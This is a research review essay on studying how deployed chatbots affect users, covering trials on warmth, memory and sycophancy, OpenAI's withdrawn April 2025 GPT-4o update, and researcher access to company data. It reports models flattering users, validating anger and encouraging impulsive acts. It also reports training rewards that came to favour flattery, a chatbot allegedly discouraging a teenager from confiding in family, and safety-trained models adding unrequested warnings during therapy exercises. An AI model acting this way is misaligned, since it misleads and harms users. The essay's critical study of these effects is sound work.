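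Usage logs can't easily fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that logs mainly show people using skills they already have. An experienced programmer and a beginner might both get working code from the same request, and the log wouldn't show that only the experienced programmer could have written it alone.

Researchers can sometimes use existing records. In a study from the Stanford review, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students began spending less time on written practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, they also did worse on written problems relative to graph problems. The researchers did not observe students using ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why both changes affected written problems.

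*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. It measures a pattern in users' practice records that it associates with AI use. A stronger pattern accompanied slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The study is observational, though, and ordinary users who were losing interest might have relied on AI more.

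If people will always have AI, unaided ability may matter little for routine tasks that AI does reliably. A company may not care whether an engineer can use Trio from memory, as long as the software works. Unaided ability matters more where people must check the result, and more still for students, who need basic skills to learn harder ones. For engineers, a better test than a quiz might be to give them AI-written code with a hidden error and see whether they find it.

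### Which results newer models may have changed

METR's finding that AI slowed developers down is probably the most out of date. The slowdown was partly due to the unreliability of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Becker and colleagues thought more reliable AI could reverse the result, and METR's later trial suggests that it has, although the size of the gain is uncertain. The Trio experiment's finding of no clear time saving may also be out of date, because a current agent could probably complete both tasks with little help.

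The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect depends more on people than on the model, because someone who does a task only once still can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. But the size of the error may well have changed. METR couldn't measure it in its follow-up because its estimate of the true effect was too unreliable.

The harm to learning probably depends mostly on whether students do the thinking themselves. A stronger model might increase the harm, since students who always get a correct solution have less reason to work through the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, even though GPT-4 was better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that the coursework rarely needed the newer model's extra ability.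 The finding is weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable and may explain things better.

The undergraduates who learned more with ordinary chatbots in recent trials may have done so because their models were better, or because they were more motivated than the Turkish high-school students. Researchers could separate these explanations by borrowing the design of METR's latest pilot. They could randomly assign similar students to an old or a new model, with the same instructions, and test them all without AI a few months later.

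## Studies that change the model and measure the person

A trial that compares an old model with a new one can show whether people do better with the new one, but not why, because the models differ in too many ways. Researchers can better isolate the cause by changing one property of a model, randomly assigning people to the different versions, and measuring the effects on them. Bastani and colleagues did something similar in the Turkish school, where GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model with different instructions. Other teams have used this design to study how a chatbot's manner affects people's relationships, judgement and wellbeing.

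### Making a model warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model behaved as if it sought a relationship with its user. Its replies ranged from formal and impersonal to warm, with jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of lived experience and signs of growing interest in the person. The team trained a steering vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies and added it to a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1), where 0 left the model unchanged.

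Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This check used doses of ±1.5, so the weaker doses in the trial may have been easier to override.

The trial ran between April and June 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. The first six outcomes are scored from 0 to 100.

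| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
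| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A company that chose among these versions by how much people liked them would pick a warm one, but people did not find it more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after a month. The confidence intervals are narrow (−0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health), so any average effect of warmth was probably small. But everyone used AI, so the comparison can't detect a harm or benefit that warm and cold models share.

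Most effects on liking and attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released since 2023. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, fairly close to the dose people found most engaging.

Liking and attachment also changed differently over time. People rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week rose in all groups, and somewhat faster with warm models. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that warm models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. The estimate was one for every 11 when they compared warm models on emotional topics with cold models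 on politics.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the main analysis counted any rise and any fall, however small, and sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model. The team also tried to measure attachment by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model or leave at once, and 44% said goodbye. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

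Discussing emotions with the model for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations harmed anyone, because the policy debates may have helped. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the model only once, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of the people who discussed emotions every day, but the team did not randomly assign people between these two groups.

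### Giving the model information about the user

Kirk and colleagues found that participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had no significant effect on how much they liked it or on their health. Memory did make them see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points out of 100.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, made this kind of personalisation their main subject. In their trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people had a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes about personal relationships on each of five days, with one of three versions of a chatbot:

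- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a description of the person, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from their answers to a long questionnaire.

Before the trial, the team registered five main questions: whether personalisation would make people feel closer to the chatbot, rely on it too much, disclose more about themselves, feel more comfortable asking AI for advice, or regret what they had shared. To test reliance, they counted how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted when listing uses for a household object. Personalisation had no significant effect on any of the five outcomes, although people in both personalised groups could tell that the chatbot had information about them.

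The null results don't rule out small effects. The team wanted 380 people in each group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but got about 330. Some exploratory results also suggest an effect. Software that counted personal disclosures in the transcripts found an average of 3.34 per conversation with the memory version and 3.04 with the control, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). The number also grew faster over the five days with the memory version. People may therefore have revealed more without noticing, which a questionnaire alone would have missed.

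It is hard to change only one thing about a chatbot. On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with prior knowledge of a person may have seemed intrusive. But the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. It differed from the control only in its instructions for personalising replies, which may have made its advice less persuasive.

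Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful. The paper also reports that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. But the published estimates mainly compare comfort with people to comfort with chatbots, and the trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish that the conversations made anyone less comfortable asking other people.

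### Agreeing with the user

Kirk and colleagues' steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the apparent effects of warmth could therefore be effects of sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery directly. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models approved of the user's actions "49% more often" than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the datasets and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

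They then ran three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

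The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers compared with the critical one, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
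| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the imagined conflicts, people also wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

These experiments show that a model's stance can change what people intend to do. They don't show that flattery was responsible, because there was no neutral version. Suppose people would have rated their willingness to repair a relationship at 5 without any advice. A gap of half a point could mean that flattery lowered it to 4.5 or that criticism raised it to 5.5. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear whether everyone in the live experiment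 should have apologised, because the team deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have been in the right.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version of the model. Between January and April 2026, they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. GPT-4o tended to flatter by default, so the team made the neutral version by sending each reply through the model a second time to remove the approving language.

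People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The team found no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how well understood people felt by other humans, both main outcomes. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. It also compares only the two chatbot versions, because the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys.

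Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,099 people each had a single conversation with a model about a conflict. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is some reason to think that criticism, as well as flattery, produced the effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The evidence is indirect, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise.

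People often prefer flattery when they have a choice. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

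Companies also change models and measure people. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. OpenAI ran one before it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The results favoured the updated version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward for answers similar to those users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

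Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9.

| Weight on main signal and user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither signal has changed, but training would now favour flattery.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that users were also more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the version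 was too sycophantic. In these accounts, the company gave more weight to the users' response than to its testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

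The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint, describes a warning in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

OpenAI admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy, and that its A/B test lacked the signals to detect it. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

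Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI could hardly have detected the sycophancy from its A/B test. In their experiments, people rated sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to use the model again, and OpenAI relied on similar measures. OpenAI tested the real product on real customers but measured proxy outcomes. A better measure might have been whether users, a month later, regretted acting on ChatGPT's advice.

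OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. These would probably catch a similar update, but they measure the model's replies rather than their effects on users. OpenAI's accounts don't include data on how the April version affected the people who used it, so the size of any harm is unknown. The company also couldn't be sure which change caused the problem, because it had made several at once.

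### Safety training and therapy

A change meant to protect users can also have unwanted effects. Suhas and colleagues argue that training models to be safe and agreeable makes them break the rules of established therapies. The models calmed patients during prolonged exposure, gave false reassurance, and inserted crisis-line details into controlled exercises.

The team found similar problems in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a patient examine and correct distorted thoughts. They gave four models 146 exercises of this kind and 29 versions with more severe symptoms. In the severe versions, one model's task completion fell from 92% to 71%, and other models added safety warnings before doing the exercise.

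Like the exposure scenarios, these exercises tested models' behaviour against clinical protocols and measured no patients, so the evidence does not fully support the title, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. A reply that breaks a protocol might delay a patient's recovery, or it might make no difference. To show that safety training is the cause, researchers would also need to compare versions of one model that differ only in that training.

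The same behaviour may be right in another setting. Someone who mentions self-harm to ChatGPT alone at night has no therapist nearby, and details of a crisis line could save their life. A developer that removed this behaviour to follow a therapy protocol more closely could put that person at risk. Heinz and colleagues' trial of Therabot measured patients' symptoms, but it tested the product as a whole. A trial combining the two approaches could give patients under clinical supervision the same chatbot with or without the safety behaviours and compare their symptoms.

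### What these trials leave out

Real products change in many ways at once, and the changes may interact. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's opinions could flatter that user more precisely, so memory might matter more in a sycophantic model than in a neutral one. Researchers can vary several properties together, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, topic and memory, but six properties with two settings each already give 64 versions.

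The trials were also short. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after one conversation, Akbulut and colleagues followed people for five days, and the longest of the main trials lasted four weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm model faded over that time, so results from one session can be misleading. Nobody knows whether the effects on attachment or social satisfaction would keep growing, level off or disappear over a year.

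Most of the outcomes in these studies are questionnaire answers. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead tracked people's step counts in a six-week study of an exercise coach built on GPT-4o, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions. With only 13 participants, the study is far too small to settle whether empathy helps, but it is another case in which ratings and behaviour differed.

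Finally, researchers in the main trials paid volunteers to talk to a chatbot, usually about topics from a list. In ordinary life, someone who found a chatbot cold or intrusive could stop using it, and someone who grew attached could talk to it for hours. A trial that fixes the length and number of conversations prevents both. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, which is some evidence that these effects are not limited to isolated people. But paid volunteers probably include very few people in the middle of a delusion or a suicidal crisis, who may be most at risk from a flattering chatbot.

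## Who can see the data

A large chatbot company's records cover many of the vulnerable people that trials with paid volunteers tend to miss. The company also knows what it changed in its product and when, which outsiders often have to guess.

Strauss and colleagues list four things that AI companies have and independent researchers lack: logs of how models respond to different people, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Companies also run experiments on their customers, such as OpenAI's A/B test before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

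These records are most useful together. Suppose a chatbot's users become lonelier in October. The company can check whether it changed the model that month, which users got the new version first, and whether those users' conversations changed before everyone else's. An outsider may not know that the model changed. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could only infer from their results that OpenAI had probably altered GPT-5 without renaming it.

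Companies can also connect conversations to what users report about themselves. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a system that samples conversations daily and a survey whose answers Anthropic linked to its usage data. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, but were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Outside researchers could not have made this comparison without Anthropic's help.

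### Substitutes for company records

Many outsiders start with WildChat, the public collection of shared conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, points out that much of it involves obsolete models and that people who share their chats may be unusual. Researchers disagree about how it is skewed. Hicke and Tomlinson found too many expert users and automated messages, while Anthropic (2026) found too much casual and creative use. Both could be right, but it is hard to correct for either skew without data on normal use, which the companies have.

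Researchers can also ask people to donate their transcripts, which lets them collect recent conversations and survey the donors. This is slow and expensive, and people probably withhold the conversations that embarrass them most. A small group of donors can also be very different from other users. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff. It estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for, a range too wide to be much use to another employer.

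Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the press. They can alert researchers to a new problem, but they can't show how common it is. Fifty reports of delusions would suggest a much higher rate if the product had a million users than if it had a billion. The databases also overrepresent dramatic events, because newspapers rarely report small harms, such as a student becoming slightly worse at algebra.

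In an outside audit, researchers pose as invented users and send messages to a product, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health. The researchers control what the user says and can repeat the test after an update. However, they choose the cases themselves, and no real person acts on the advice.

Court filings sometimes reveal what happened to one person over months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. They also describe the chatbot discouraging him from talking to his family and mentioning suicide six times as often as he did. A random sample of single conversations could not show how his use changed. But lawsuits concern extreme cases, and the lawyers on one side choose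 which passages to quote. The Center also advised the family's legal team, so it isn't a neutral source.

### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Anthropic believes no AI company had done this before for public, independent research. It chose the groups in February because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

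Each group signed an agreement that let Anthropic review the research for four things: users' privacy, information that could help people break Anthropic's usage rules, Anthropic's confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic had no other say over the content, and the groups could publish findings inconvenient for it.

The groups then wrote the questions that Claude would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions for Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for summarising conversations. The groups tried their questions on WildChat and could then revise them one last time. After Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final versions, the company ran them on conversations from April and May and paid for the runs.

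The researchers received only the grouped results. Before sharing them, Anthropic's staff read every description and changed or removed those that revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They told the researchers why they had done so.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 249,834 on Claude.ai | About 250,000 on Claude.ai | About 250,000 in Claude Code |
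| Subject | How people divide work with Claude | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Descriptions altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations affected | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

The Oxford percentages exclude the badly phrased question for which Anthropic withheld all the answers. The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results and share a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool. It has published the data the partners received.

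All the conversations in the pilot came from people on free or individual paid plans. It left out companies with Team or Enterprise accounts and those that build their own products on Claude through the API. Strauss and colleagues had already criticised Anthropic's summarising tool for covering the users of its app but not its business customers. The pilot also leaves out those customers, so it provides no information about, say, patients who use a hospital's chatbot built on Claude.

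Anthropic also gave the data to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to prevent this by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a group. That would protect people better but hide more of the rare harms that outside researchers might want to find.

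The trial runs on WildChat worked less well, because some questions that produced sensible categories there produced misleading ones on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's own researchers avoid this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The partners couldn't do that because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

### What the three groups found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues published the Stanford results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* in November 2026. They asked Claude to judge what would happen if each task went wrong. Claude rated 56% of the tasks as consequential or high-stakes, meaning they affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes.

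Anthropic summarised this as more than half of Claude conversations, which is too high. The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (56% of the remaining 66%). The paper also reports that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this excludes the roughly 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn. The 117,544 teaching conversations are 47% of the total.

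In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. People used Claude's output unchanged less often when the stakes were higher, 21% of the time for the most trivial tasks and 13% for the most serious. About half of conversations contained some friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues describe much of this friction as productive because it led to clarification or learning, but that was Claude's judgement from the text, and nobody tested whether the users had learned anything.

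It is hard to know how accurate these ratings are. For each question, the Stanford team compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. This is a sensible way to improve the questions, but it is a poor test of accuracy because the team adjusted the instructions to fit those same conversations. A fair test would have used new conversations, ideally with Claude. The paper also draws conclusions about "the workforce" from a sample that excludes business accounts.

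The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic described the pilot. Oxford researchers found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, and pushed back more where Claude refused or disagreed. It is unclear whether Claude's warmth made users more positive, because cheerful users may draw warmer replies. Users' mix of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled what another study had found in people browsing the web.

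METR had Claude estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI, then compared this with the time it actually took. Newer models appeared to save significantly more time than older ones. To check the method, METR compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But estimates can correlate perfectly with the true times and still be far too high. If tasks that took one, two and three hours get estimates of two, four and six, the method will double every saving. The comparison between models could still hold, because the error would inflate the savings from both by the same factor. It would be less reliable if people gave the newer model different kinds of tasks.

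### How independent the pilot was

The researchers were largely independent in what they asked and concluded. They designed their own studies, and the agreements protected their right to publish. METR has also criticised Anthropic in its review of the company's *Risk Report*.

The three groups were much less independent in collecting their evidence. Anthropic chose the partners, ran the tool, paid for it, decided what to remove, and used its own model, Claude, to read the conversations. If Claude consistently misjudged some of its own behaviour, such as flattery, none of the groups could have discovered this by reading a sample of the conversations.

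Shao and colleagues write in the Stanford paper that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies from the data. But Anthropic writes that it shared most of the material on misuse and withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. Someone who read only the Stanford paper could wrongly assume that the data contain no misuse.

The missing conversations hardly affect estimates of common behaviour. Even if users had led in none of the missing 4.28%, the share of conversations led by users would fall only from 72% to about 69%. But the missing conversations could greatly affect estimates of rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, and 4.28% is more than 50 times that rate. The removed conversations may have had nothing to do with delusions, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic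 on that.

Each study was also limited to a separate random sample from a short period. None of the groups could follow a person from one month to the next or link conversations to a survey, as Anthropic does in its own research. So although they had more access than other outsiders, they could not study whether anyone became more dependent, more skilled or lonelier.

The Center for Humane Technology objects to such partnerships in general. Researchers need contacts inside the company to get one, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they hope for another. The agreements in Anthropic's pilot address the right to publish, but they can't remove this incentive to hold back.

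### A proposal for tiered access

Strauss and colleagues would replace such invitations with a standing system, modelled partly on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses of AI, companies would provide three streams of data through a secure connection:

- logs of events, with random noise added so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in them
- technical traces of what the system did, such as its inputs, outputs and decisions
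- a record of each model's version, training methods and known limitations

With all three, a researcher could notice a change in a chatbot's behaviour and trace it to a particular model version. Verified academics would receive samples of limited size. Accredited auditors could see more after signing confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

The proposal also includes safe harbours, which protect people from legal action if they act in good faith. Strauss and colleagues compare this to the rules requiring American banks to report suspected crimes. The law shields banks from lawsuits for reporting and punishes those who fail to report or who misuse the information.

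The comparison with bank reports works for regulators but less well for researchers. Banks send these reports to a government agency, and it is illegal to reveal that a report exists. Research on users would have little value if nobody could publish it.

### Privacy, secrets, cost and liability

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, so privacy is the most serious objection to wider access. One answer is to let researchers query the data without receiving it. The Center for Humane Technology cites the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, in which hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records and return only the answers. Anthropic Insights works similarly for one company, and the Center would like a shared system covering several.

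This works best for simple counts. The random noise that Strauss and colleagues propose would barely affect a count of 10,000 conversations, but it could swamp a count of 20. People whom researchers follow over time are also harder to protect. Anthropic argues that combining its studies would not help anyone identify users, because each study has its own sample and dates, but it would have to reconsider this if researchers followed the same people. Researchers need months of conversations to study dependence or lost skills, and those reveal much more about a person than one conversation does.

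Asking people for permission would probably be better for such studies. UK Biobank has followed the health of half a million volunteers for years, and approved researchers from any country can use its data. A similar project could ask chatbot users to share their conversations and health records. The volunteers would not represent all users, but they would know what they had agreed to.

Companies also have trade secrets, such as how they train their models. Tiered access protects some of these, since an academic studying loneliness needs to know when a model changed but not how the company trained it. Confidentiality agreements can protect secrets that researchers do need to see, but readers may then have to trust conclusions they can't check, as with METR's redacted assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's own research.

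Strauss and colleagues argue that companies already record this information in standard formats and could share it with minimal effort. The pilot suggests otherwise, because Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive and isn't yet sure how far it can expand the programme. Much of the work went into revising questions and reviewing results, which a standard file format wouldn't speed up. A permanent system might need fewer resources for each study, because researchers could learn from one another's questions.

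Firms also fear that evidence of harm will be used against them in court. A safe harbour would reduce this fear. A narrow one would only stop people from suing a company merely for giving records to researchers, but a broad one might also stop an injured user from relying on what the researchers found. That would be a serious drawback, since lawsuits such as the Raine family's are among the few ways in which private records have reached the public.

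Another weakness of voluntary access is that a company that lets researchers find problems in its product may look worse than a competitor that shares nothing. A law requiring every large company to give researchers access would remove this disadvantage.

### What the law requires

The European Union has begun to create such a duty. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million.

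OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of the service, pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and give approved researchers access to data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the deadline for complying, four months after notification, at January 2027. Researchers may request data only to study "systemic risks", but the Act's definition includes serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They apply through a national regulator and must publish their results free of charge. If a request would expose the company's trade secrets, the company can ask for it to be changed.

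It is less clear which conversations the duty covers. Before the designation, lawyers debated whether a service that writes its own answers instead of listing links was a search engine, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it was. The Commission has settled that point for ChatGPT. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties as applying to its search function, and expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. If the duty covers only conversations that use search, researchers could request the records of someone who had ChatGPT search the web for their symptoms, but not of someone who confided in it for months without using search.

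ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The designation does not give researchers a right to the records of Claude or Character.AI.

Two California laws passed in 2025 require companies to report to the state, but neither gives researchers access to conversations. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but it is mainly about catastrophic risks. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in crisis or because the chatbot got better at detecting crises, and it would not show whether anyone got help.

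AI companies also promised outside audits under a White House accord in September 2026. The promise does not give researchers a right of access. The audits would provide evidence about users only if the auditors examined what happened to them as well as how the companies control their models.

### A coalition on psychological effects

Some researchers are organising without waiting for the companies. According to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), psychologists and civil society leaders met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. Chatterjee reported for the American broadcaster NPR that lawyers and parents also attended (*New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026).

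SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research: mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity, dependence, people's beliefs and information, and child development. They called for shared research infrastructure, better coordination with industry, and an evidence review that researchers would keep up to date. The coalition also plans to coordinate funding.

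The agenda includes people whom company data can miss, such as children. Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT excluded anyone who gave their age as under 18. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the meeting, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that over half used chatbots.

Several of the coalition's backers are campaign groups, including the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay, which works to protect children from technology companies. The coalition was called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition when Fairplay (2026) announced its launch in February. Its members have reason to look for harm, just as AI companies have reason to look for benefits. Both the coalition and the companies would be more convincing if they published their research plans before seeing the data and let critics check the results.

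## What a study of deployment has to establish

Publishing a research plan in advance helps only if the planned study could support the claim people will draw from it. A claim such as "this chatbot helps its users" contains several smaller claims, and a study can establish most of them without establishing the main one.

### Six requirements

To say that a system helps or harms its users, researchers have to show:

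1. who used it, and which version
2. what those people would have done otherwise
3. that it changed an outcome that matters in itself
4. how long the change lasted
5. who gained and who lost
6. which property of the model or product caused the change

The version matters because products change, sometimes under the same name. Many researchers don't report it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found only 84 randomised trials among 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Of the 58 trials that named a model, half gave no version, date or other detail that would identify it. (The count seems to rely on titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text.)

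What a result means depends on what the AI is compared with, since a medical chatbot could be better than nothing but worse than a search engine. It is also hard to keep a comparison group from using AI, because anyone can open another chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking what people use but still comparing the groups as assigned. If researchers dropped everyone in the comparison group who used AI, the people left would be unusually compliant, and the groups would differ in more than their access to AI.

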